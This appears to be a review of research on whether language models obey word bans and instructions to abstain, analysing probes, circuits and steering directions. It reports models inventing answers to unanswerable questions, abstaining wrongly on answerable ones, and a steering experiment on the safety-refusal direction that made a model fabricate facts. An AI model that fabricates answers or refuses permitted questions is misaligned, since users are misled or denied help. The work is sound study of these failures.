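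Priming therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the failures. In another 40%, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability but not by enough, which fits wrong resolution. In the remaining 33%, the probability fell by no more than 0.1. The model may have lost the ban in these cases, or it may have represented the ban without using it. Rana did not train a probe to detect the ban, so the results can't distinguish these two explanations.

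Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, make the broader claim that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it. They tested nine open models and inserted up to 1,024 tokens of other text after the ban. But their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after the longest inserted texts. A word would probably be more likely soon after any mention of it, so this measure doesn't show that the word was more likely with the ban than without it.

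Mann and colleagues also disabled individual attention heads and found the strongest effects, in both directions, in the middle layers. Rana's results point to later layers, but the studies used different models and measures, and Mann and colleagues examined only attention heads.

### Is negative wording harder to follow?

Models might be worse at following negative instructions, such as a ban on a word. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by wording the same requirement in several ways. They gave nine models 100 short tasks that required answers with a set number of words, and collected three responses to each prompt. The table shows the instructions for an eight-word answer.

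| Instruction | Responses with the right number of words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly eight words" | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words" | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight" | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" | 33.8% |

Compliance was 21 points lower with the negative instruction than with the first one, and 18 points lower with an affirmative instruction that was longer and put the number at the end. Much of the apparent effect of negative wording may therefore come from length and word order. The negative instruction and the longer affirmative one also differ in other ways, so the 3-point difference between them does not measure the effect of negation.

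Results with other wordings suggest that a familiar phrase may matter more than whether the instruction is negative. In a test of 11 models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" did as well as the plain instruction (50.1% against 49.5%). In the word-count tests, instructions that kept the phrase "exactly eight words" lost at most 7 points, whether affirmative or negative, while those that dropped it lost between 9 and 31. Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

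Results also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49% with the plain instruction to 5% with the negative one, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose slightly from 81% to 83%. Opus did much worse, at 36%, with the affirmative instruction that ended with the number.

In another test, models had to use a given keyword exactly once. Phrasing the instruction in terms of avoidance lowered compliance from 77% to 44% across six models, mainly because the models left the keyword out. This is the opposite of priming, since mentioning the word in an avoidance instruction made the models use it less.

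Zhan and colleagues' results weaken the idea that negative wording is always harder for models. But they did not test bans on words, so their results don't show whether a ban works better if it avoids naming the word. Rana suggests replacing "Do not say Paris" with "Do not mention any cities", but did not test such alternatives.

### Why the same ban can work in longer text

The failure rates Rana reported seem to conflict with results from longer responses, where models reliably avoided banned words. But perhaps they did so only because they would rarely have used those words anyway.

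*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the party game Taboo. The models had to describe a word in Italian, using at most 30 words and none of five closely related words. The table shows how many of the 194 descriptions contained at least one forbidden word exactly as listed.

| Model | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 2.6% |
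| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 55.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | 45.9% | 1.0% |

Without a ban, about half of the descriptions contained a word from the forbidden list, so the models were strongly inclined to use these words. They still usually avoided them when told to. One likely reason is that a description can be phrased in many ways without a given word. In Rana's test, the model could not write "the city on the Seine" because the prompt required a single word. It had to break the ban or give a worse answer, so some failures may reflect a conflict between the ban and the question.

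Because of probability, a ban is also more effective in longer text than in a one-word answer. Suppose a ban divides a word's odds by 100 wherever the word could appear. If "Paris" has a 99% chance of being a one-word answer, the ban reduces its odds from 99 to 1 to roughly even, so the model still answers "Paris" about half of the time.

Now suppose that a word has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each of 500 positions in a text. Without a ban, it would appear in 39% of texts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If the ban divides its odds by 100 at every position, it would appear in only about 0.5%. The same reduction in odds can therefore look almost perfect in an essay and unreliable in a one-word answer.

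Rana's numbers come from one model with 7 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, and they may not apply to larger models or to models that reason. In the Taboo test, GPT-OSS-20B broke the ban much less often when it reasoned, but Candussio and colleagues applied a penalty for repeated words only in that condition. Such penalties often also count words in the prompt, so this one may have directly lowered the probability of the forbidden words.

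## Does a model recognise questions on which it should abstain?

An instruction to abstain on certain questions rules out answering them at all, whereas a ban on a word restricts only how the answer is phrased. To follow an instruction to abstain, a model must be able to identify the questions it covers. A model may need to abstain for at least four reasons, and each requires it to detect something different.

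| Reason to abstain | Example | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Who won a minor chess tournament in 1987? | It never learned a fact that others know |
| Missing context | How much medicine does my dog need at 5 mg per kg? | The prompt doesn't give the dog's weight |
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | She won only two |
| Impossible question | Did people invent mathematics or discover it? | Nobody has a settled answer |

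Whether knowledge is missing depends on the model, since one may know who won the tournament and another may not. In the other three cases, the right response is the same for every model.

### How often models abstain

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which mainly cover the last three rows of the table. For some of the maths and science questions, they deleted everything before the final question, so the model had to calculate a total without the quantities. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, which is a generous standard. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses and was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

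The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers and almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made little difference, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and they abstained less even on maths and science questions. When one of them, s1.1, had more tokens for reasoning, it answered more questions correctly but did not abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less.

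These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but there is some evidence of the same pattern in newer ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan actions for robots, using 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. It reports that size had little effect on abstention within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family and that more reasoning effort lowered it. Six models from several developers abstained 41.3% of the time on average when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

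A model can abstain often without recognising which questions it should abstain on. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". In one version the options included the correct answer, and in the other a wrong answer replaced it.

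Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the correct answer was available, from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. An abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret if it was measured only on questions with the correct answer missing. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), for example, GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" for 38.2% of such clinical questions, but it might have chosen that option almost as often with the correct answer present.

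Judging by its scores, ChatGPT Astra chose the correct answer for about 34% of the questions when that answer was available, and a wrong one for about 3%. When the correct answer was removed, it chose a wrong one for about 26%. So it seems to have switched to a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on roughly two-thirds of the questions it had answered correctly. Even when it answered correctly, it may have been choosing the most plausible option without knowing the fact that would rule out the others.

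### When the prompt orders the model to abstain

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave models a system prompt telling them to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. When given 100 questions without any evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, while GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38.

A smaller test is more informative because it also included ten answerable questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on only one of these, but on all 40 questions with missing or conflicting evidence. They evidently applied the condition rather than abstaining by default. However, the models are old, the test is small, and missing evidence is easy to notice when the space for it is empty.

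*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on a harder version of this task. The prompt told them to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a maths problem lacked information or had no solution. The table shows how often they abstained on unanswerable problems from the SUM and UMWP datasets.

| Model | SUM | UMWP |
|---|---|---|
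| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 30.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 47.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 82.3% |

These are disobeyed instructions, and they were common even in the best of these models. In one failure, a model invented a $9.99 handling charge to calculate a price. In others, the model went back and forth about the flaw until it reached the 10,000-token limit. The larger model in each family did better, unlike in AbstentionBench, but by only 2 points in two of the four comparisons.

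Explicitly telling models to abstain when appropriate helps. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Adding a one-line instruction to this effect raised the share of correct responses, including correct abstentions, from 32–43% to 58–66%. So many of the failures without the instruction happened because nobody had asked the models to abstain.

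But a model can abstain more often without following the rule it was given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) told models to answer only if their probability of being correct was above a stated threshold. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, although models following the rule would have abstained at least as often at the higher threshold.

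The models largely ignored the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct. If that probability is 70%, for example, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. A failure to recognise uncertainty can't explain this result, because the prompt supplied the probability. Larger models may do better, since four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as the threshold rose.

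Models also struggle with rules that depend on whether they have just abstained. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tested fourteen models with a prompt that required them to report a confidence of 0 if they had given no substantive answer. After abstaining, they reported 0 between 6.9% and 79.6% of the time. Some reported values such as 0.95, perhaps because they were rating their confidence in the decision to abstain.

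### Do models notice the problem while reasoning?

Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning models often recognise that a problem is unanswerable but answer it anyway. To test this, they interrupted the models' reasoning at several points in failed runs and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had reached the token limit, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. The share was lower, but still notable, in runs where the model had invented an answer.

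The researchers also asked the models at each point to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often gave a correct explanation. This is weaker evidence of recognition, because it shows only that the models could find the flaw after being told there was one. A useful control would be to make the same request about answerable problems and count how often the models invent a flaw.

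Liu and colleagues then trained linear probes on activations from the reasoning to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, exceeding 80% accuracy for most models by the end. But by then the model may already have written that information is missing, so the probes may add little to what a reader could learn from the text.

The probes' accuracy also covers problems on which the model abstained correctly. Suppose half of the problems are unanswerable and the model abstains on 54% of those, as Qwen3-14B did on SUM. A probe that classified every answerable problem and every correct abstention correctly, but missed every failure to abstain, would still be 77% accurate. If the model abstained on only 17%, the same probe would be 58% accurate, and a probe would have to detect many of the failures to score above 80%. The evidence for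 hidden recognition is therefore stronger for models that rarely abstain.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured recognition separately from abstention. A judge model read the tested model's reasoning and assessed whether it had recognised that information was missing. The table shows the results for two models after reinforcement learning on questions with missing information. The last column gives the minimum share of failures to abstain in which the model had recognised the problem.

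| Model | Noticed the problem | Abstained | Failures after noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 77.8% | 63.6% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 52.7% | 25% |

The last column follows from the other two. Qwen3 answered 36.4% of the questions when it should have abstained, and it had noticed the problem in at least 14.2 of those 36.4 percentage points. The true shares would be higher if the models sometimes abstained without mentioning missing information, but that should be rare. In most of the failures that remained after this training, the models therefore probably never mentioned the problem in their reasoning, and "err knowingly" describes a substantial minority of these failures.

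Expressing doubt in its reasoning also doesn't always mean that a model has recognised a question as unanswerable, since a model that doubts everything will doubt those questions too. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in models' reasoning than in their final answers. But when the judge also read the reasoning, it counted more abstentions on answerable questions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself.

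### Could a probe be reading the style of the question?

Researchers can avoid the problem of visible reasoning by probing the model before it writes anything. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe at the last prompt token, at layer 15 of 32, distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two types). About 1,030 of the dataset's 3,369 questions are unanswerable, for example because they are subjective or ask about the future. Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of these.

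The apparent gap between representation and behaviour is large, but the model also abstained on about 27% of the answerable questions, so its abstentions didn't follow the distinction that the probe detected. This may be partly because "answerable" here means that someone knows the answer, even if Llama doesn't. Llama would have been right to abstain on a trivia question it couldn't answer.

In the activations, the answerable questions were also slightly further from the unanswerable questions that Llama answered than from those on which it abstained. This is surprising if the signal represents a need to abstain, but less so if it represents a type of question. A model asked whether people invented or discovered mathematics can reasonably discuss both views, and a judge may count that as an answer. The judge here was a model with 3 billion parameters, and its labels were checked on only 15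 responses.

The 97.4% also has no text-only baseline. Kamiński and colleagues found that a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the words in each question, had an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware. The dataset's answerable questions come from existing trivia and fact-based sets, while its unanswerable ones were written separately, so the two groups differ in style. KUQ, another dataset of questions to which nobody knows the answer, has the same flaw. A TF-IDF classifier trained on either dataset had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so even successful transfer between them could be due to style.

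Matched pairs provide a better test. SUM pairs an answerable maths problem with a version that a small edit has made unanswerable. MuSiQue keeps the question the same but replaces a passage needed to answer it with a similar one that doesn't help. TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue. The SUM score is below chance, probably because the training data often contained a test problem's near-twin with the opposite label. The probes scored at least 0.44 higher than TF-IDF on all the maths and passage datasets, in six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They must therefore detect more than the style of the question.

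Style doesn't explain all of the SelfAware signal. Kamiński and colleagues removed from the activations everything that the TF-IDF features could predict, and probes on the remainder still scored 0.81 to 0.92. A probe can therefore reflect both style and something closer to answerability, and a high score doesn't show how much each contributes.

The probes also seem to detect different things depending on why a question is unanswerable. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on one dataset and tested on another.

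| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with missing information | Other maths problems with missing information | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Passages without the answer | Other passages without the answer | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| SelfAware (nobody knows the answer) | SUM (missing information) | 0.46 to 0.57 |

The last row suggests that a model represents "nobody knows this" separately from "this problem lacks a number". But after the researchers removed what TF-IDF could predict, the score in that row rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models. The SelfAware probe may therefore have failed to transfer partly because of the style it had learned. Kamiński and colleagues consider the question unresolved.

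Probes trained on single questions also failed in conversations where the user revealed the necessary details one turn at a time. In 74% to 98% of these conversations, they indicated too early that the model had enough information, by one to two turns on average. Probes trained on such conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but a classifier using only the user's words reached 0.91.

### Recognising missing knowledge

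So far, "recognise" has meant that a model's activations distinguish flawed questions from sound ones. A question that the model lacks the knowledge to answer may have no flaw, so to recognise it the model would have to represent something about itself. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests this with 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ends.

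Adding activations from Qwen3-1.7B to the prompt's features barely improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct. The activations were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, with an accuracy of 89.4% compared with 82.0% for the words of the question alone. The same gain was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, and the Llama gain is too small to distinguish from noise.

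Predicting whether a model will refuse a question is different from recognising whether it knows the answer. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about recent events, nearly all of which mention a year. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure facts, although it answered 102 of them wrongly. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on the date in the question than on whether it knows the answer.

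The probe's direction supports this interpretation. When the author passed it through the model's final scoring step, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe was mainly detecting that the model was about to write those words. This model's activations show a decision to refuse much more clearly than any recognition that it should refuse.

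Apparent self-knowledge can also reflect how hard a problem is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. On logic problems, features such as the length of the required proof predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did. Hidden states still carried a signal about correctness when two answers to the same problem were compared, which difficulty can't explain, but those hidden states came from after the model had started writing.

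The gain from activations is larger for some models. On two larger sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, activations from Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness 24.9 and 21.3 points better than the best prompt features. For Qwen3-1.7B, the margins were 4.4 and 9.6 points. Most of Llama's advantage remained when the author excluded refusals, and Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over simple guessing when tested on a different dataset. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA.

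Training may explain the difference. Llama 3's developers describe a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma mention nothing similar. However, the model families differ in many other ways, and no experiment has varied this stage alone. The probe may also be detecting how familiar the names in a question are. That would weaken a claim that the model recognises impossible questions, but recognising missing knowledge may largely be a matter of detecting unfamiliar names.

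## Why does a model that recognises an unanswerable question still answer it?

Three papers from August to November 2026 are relevant to why models answer questions even when their activations distinguish them as unanswerable. One describes a late correction that doesn't outweigh an earlier push towards answering, which would be wrong resolution. Another describes a signal of impossibility that isn't properly connected to refusal, which would be an unused representation. The third compares the directions behind several kinds of abstention.

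### A margin between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the open questions in KUQ and on questions about passages from MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0. The passages may not contain the answer.

The researchers collected 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. At the decision position, they calculated the commit-abstain margin:

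margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The margin's sign matched the model's actual response 97.6% of the time.

Direct logit attribution splits this margin into a contribution from each attention head and feed-forward layer. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Part of the model | Contribution | Running total |
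|---|---|---|
| Starting vector and fixed terms | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Early attention head | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| Middle feed-forward layer | +3.0 | 5.0 |
| Late attention head | −1.2 | 3.8 |
| Late feed-forward layer | −2.3 | 1.5 |

Both late components push the model towards abstaining, but the best answering token is still about 4.5 times (e^1.5) as likely as the best abstaining token. If the last layer had contributed −4.0, the total would be −0.2 and the model would abstain.

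One of the paper's real cases looks similar. Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. A feed-forward layer about two-thirds of the way through the network contributed +8.3, more than the total margin of 7.9. Two later feed-forward layers contributed −2.3 and −2.7, which was not enough to change the outcome. The case also shows that the labels can be debatable. KUQ labels the question unanswerable, but the model's reply, that data sharing and patient engagement can help, seems reasonable.

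### The models err in both directions

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and datasets. Much of the relevant information had therefore reached the logits, as in Villuri and colleagues' logic task. But the margin favoured answering for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

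Much of the problem seems to be that the models separate answerable from unanswerable questions imperfectly. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, but in their results the models also wrongly abstained on 29% of answerable questions. If a build-up of commitment were the main problem, the models should answer too often overall, and on average they didn't. With an AUROC of 0.81, moving the cut-off would mostly replace one kind of error with the other.

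Some models did have a misplaced cut-off for abstaining, though it did not always make them answer too often. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of the unanswerable questions but also abstained on 74% of the answerable ones.

It is also unclear whether the wrong answers broke an instruction, so the 27% measures missed abstentions but not necessarily disobedience. The paper describes its prompts as zero-shot (containing no worked examples) but does not print their wording. Some of the models' opening words, such as "Unanswerable" and "Indeterminate", hint that the prompts offered abstention as an option.

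### Finding the circuit

To find the components that matter most for this choice, the researchers gave each candidate component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They kept the model itself unchanged and trained only the gates, in three phases:

1. Train the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Continue from there with added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stay closed count as "abstention-promoting".
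3. Go back to the result of the first phase and add pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stay open count as "commitment-promoting".

Components that follow the pressure both times count as irrelevant. The rest form what the paper calls the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%). The researchers ran the procedure from ten random starting points and kept only components that received the same label in at least eight runs.

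The two labels are misleading because they describe how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question, not whether the component favours answering. The first row below is the paper's example, and the second follows from the same rule.

| Average contribution on answerable questions | Average contribution on unanswerable questions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |
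| 0 | −2.0 | Commitment-promoting |

The component in the first row pushes the model towards answering every question, and most strongly when the question has no answer. Training closes its gate because the model separates answerable from unanswerable questions better without it. The component in the second row pushes the model towards abstaining on unanswerable questions and no others, so training keeps its gate open, and it gets the "commitment" label.

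The paper claims that commitment comes first and correction later. In all ten models, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones over the first 80% of the layers. Given what the labels mean, this mainly shows that components that help separate the questions tend to come earlier.

The running total of the margin is better evidence for a late correction, because it doesn't depend on the labels. Nguyen and colleagues compared unanswerable questions on which the model abstained with those it answered. In both groups, the total rose through the first 80% of the layers. It then fell sharply below zero when the model abstained, but when the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the layers before falling. The totals had to separate at some point because the final margins have opposite signs, but they could have separated earlier. Rana found a similar pattern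 with banned words, where successes and failures diverged from layer 22 of 28.

### Removing and amplifying the components

The researchers then removed each group of components from the models and counted how many decisions changed.

| Removed components | Switched from abstaining to answering | Switched from answering to abstaining | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
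| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Removing the same number of random components outside the circuit lowered AUROC by about 0.07, so the commitment-promoting components matter more than most for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing the commitment-promoting components also makes models answer more, as expected if many of them detect unanswerable questions, like the second row of the previous table. The paper calls this result counterintuitive.

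The figures for the abstention-promoting components are averages that depend heavily on two models. In Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, removing these components switched 53% and 45% of decisions from abstaining to answering, and almost none the other way. In the other eight models, it switched an average of 9.2% in one direction and 9.5% in the other. For most of the models, this test does not show that the components favour abstention.

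Amplifying the components gives clearer support for their names. When the researchers multiplied the output of abstention-promoting components by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, and wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect. But removing the commitment-promoting components also led to more answers, so they can't simply push the model in one direction.

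Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 10 or more nearly eliminated wrongful abstention, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions when the abstention-promoting components were multiplied by 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components are too weak to guarantee abstention.

A simpler explanation is that the model may produce an almost arbitrary token when one component overwhelms the rest of the activation. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so an arbitrary token nearly always counts as an answer, whichever component caused it. This fits the results for eight of the ten models, where milder amplification of the abstention-promoting components reduced the share of wrong answers, but multiplying them by 1,000 brought it back to within about two percentage points of where it started.

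A second case study also raises doubts about whether the circuit makes the decision. Ministral 3B read that Labour's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and was then asked whose key figures had returned. It wrongly answered about Labour, with a margin of +1.4. The 20 largest contributions from the circuit add up to −5.2, in favour of abstaining. The circuit's 26 other components could have added at most about 3.5, so the circuit as a whole still favoured abstaining, and at least 3 points towards answering must have come from the rest of the model.

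The margin often falls in the last layers, and falls too little when the model fails, so in that sense the correction is real. The evidence that a small set of components produces both the commitment and the correction is weaker. A small classifier trained on those components' contributions made better abstention decisions than the margin alone, which shows that the contributions are informative but doesn't show that they cause the failure.

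### A signal that refusal does not use

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that are impossible to answer by definition. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Another asks for the result of `(1).startswith("1")` in Python, which causes an error because numbers have no such function. Du and Hu used a language model to generate 800 pairs of maths questions and 800 pairs of code questions, each matching a possible operation with a similar impossible one. Every prompt began with "Answer concisely", and none told the model to point out an impossible question.

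To find a direction for impossibility, they took activations at the last prompt token in a layer near the middle of the network. They removed the 100 directions along which answerable questions varied most, which mainly reflect features such as topic and format. They then subtracted the average activation for answerable questions from the average for impossible ones. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the resulting direction separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.907 without the removal step.

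These averages hide large differences between kinds of question. In a breakdown for eight models, AUROC was at least 0.97 for division by zero, where the prompt contains an obvious clue. It was 0.67 to 0.87 for undefined trigonometric values and 0.63 to 0.89 for the Python error above. The paper's two opening examples therefore come from categories where the signal is fairly weak. For matrices with no inverse, which a model can identify only by calculation, three of the eight models scored between 0.55 and 0.62. Models may get some of these questions wrong because they fail to recognise the problem.

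Du and Hu then compared the impossibility direction with the one that drives refusals of harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues had found that subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction that controls such refusals. The usual way to compare two directions a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

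A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles, so moving an activation along one does not change its score along the other. The average cosine between the impossibility and safety refusal directions was 0.087. Moving an activation 10 units towards "impossible" would therefore move it less than 1 unit towards refusal.

The low cosine depends on removing the variation that answerable questions share. In the full activations, the cosine averaged 0.240 and reached 0.781 for Gemma 3 4B on code. Du and Hu attribute most of this overlap to topic and format. But a model's later layers receive the full activations, in which the safety direction alone separated possible from impossible maths questions with an average AUROC of 0.834. A component that responded only to that direction would still receive a good deal of information about whether a question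 is impossible.

The angle seems to have existed before the models learned to refuse. The researchers compared six models with their versions from before instruction training, and the cosine differed by 0.037 on average. They think training built a refusal mechanism without connecting it to the models' existing signal that a question can't be answered.

### Does the angle explain the wrong answers?

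The models often handled impossible questions correctly without refusing. In samples from four models, they noted the problem in 184 of the 386 responses that the researchers could classify, for example by calling a value undefined. None of the responses used standard refusal language such as "I cannot answer". A model has no reason to refuse the cotangent question, because "undefined" is the correct answer. The impossibility and safety directions were nearly orthogonal in these same models, which succeeded about half of the time, so the angle between the directions can't by itself explain the failures.

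A more relevant comparison is between successes and failures on impossible questions only. The researchers subtracted the average activation when the model gave an ordinary answer from the average when it noted the problem. The resulting direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction. This positive value means that the impossibility signal was, on average, stronger when the model noted the problem than when it missed it. Some failures may therefore start with weak recognition rather than a failure to act on strong recognition. However, the samples contained only about 50 questions for each model and subject, and the difference may arise because models noticed the problem more often in the easier categories.

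Steering experiments show that the impossibility direction can affect the output. Du and Hu added it while four models answered possible questions, and subtracted it on impossible questions whose flaw the models had noted earlier. They measured the share of responses that changed, minus the share that changed with a random direction of the same size. The table shows the best result over four steering strengths, in percentage points.

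| Model and subject | Possible questions newly treated as impossible | Impossible questions newly answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, maths | 33 | 38 |
| Mistral 7B, code | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B, code | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B, code | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B, code | 22 | 24 |

Results on maths were less consistent in the other three models. Qwen3 14B, for example, often produced broken text before the intervention changed many of its answers.

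Steering along the signal's direction changed the model's behaviour, so the results fit a weak connection between the signal and the output better than no connection. The pushes were 5 to 40 times the standard deviation of activations along that direction, whereas an AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to a natural gap of only about two standard deviations between possible and impossible questions. For Mistral 7B on code, pushes of 5 and 10 standard deviations made the model treat only 2% more of the possible questions as impossible, and a push of 40 raised this to 35%.

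Neither test in the table repairs a failure. A cruder experiment on 16 models came closer by testing whether steering reduced the share of impossible questions they answered. At the best steering strength, that share fell by an average of 13 percentage points for maths and 9 for code, but by less than half a point for questions about passages that did not contain the answer. Du and Hu therefore limit their conclusions to formal impossibility.

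### Directions for three kinds of abstention

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons to abstain within the same model. A question may be ambiguous, it may require knowledge the model lacks, or answering it may conflict with human values. To isolate each reason, they used another language model to build pairs of prompts, with both prompts in a pair following the same template:

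| Reason to abstain | The model should abstain | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Human values | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan |

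For each reason, they averaged the activations at the last token over 64 pairs, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the resulting direction to length 1. They then added or subtracted this direction at each layer of Qwen3-4B and tested the model on 128 new pairs.

Steering in the middle layers worked for each of the three reasons, while random directions had no clear effect. Directions from matched pairs changed behaviour more than those from separately collected datasets, which probably also captured differences in topic and style. But steering also made the model abstain on more of the questions it should have answered. Like changing the cut-off, it made the model abstain more overall without helping it choose which questions to abstain on.

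Steering along one direction also affected behaviour associated with another. Before steering, the model replied that it could not recall Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. When the researchers subtracted the human-values direction, it named an actress who had supposedly played her. An intervention meant to reduce unnecessary refusals could therefore also make a model invent more facts.

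Yet the directions were far from identical. At the layers where each worked best, the cosine was 0.190 between missing knowledge and human values, 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.092 between ambiguity and human values. Itai and colleagues conclude that the directions share a component, while Du and Hu describe a cosine of 0.087 as nearly orthogonal. The two descriptions are compatible. Two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is not due to chance. But it is small. Even at a cosine of 0.190, the component of one direction that lies along the other accounts for less than 4% of its squared length.

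That small overlap may not account for the effects on other kinds of abstention. In the example, applying the human-values direction at a strength of 16 moves an activation only about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction. Subtracting the human-values direction also affected ambiguous questions, while subtracting the ambiguity direction left refusals of harmful requests unchanged. Overlap can't explain that difference, because the cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is subtracted. A likely reason is that the model refused every harmful request before steering, so mild steering may not have been enough to change any of those decisions.

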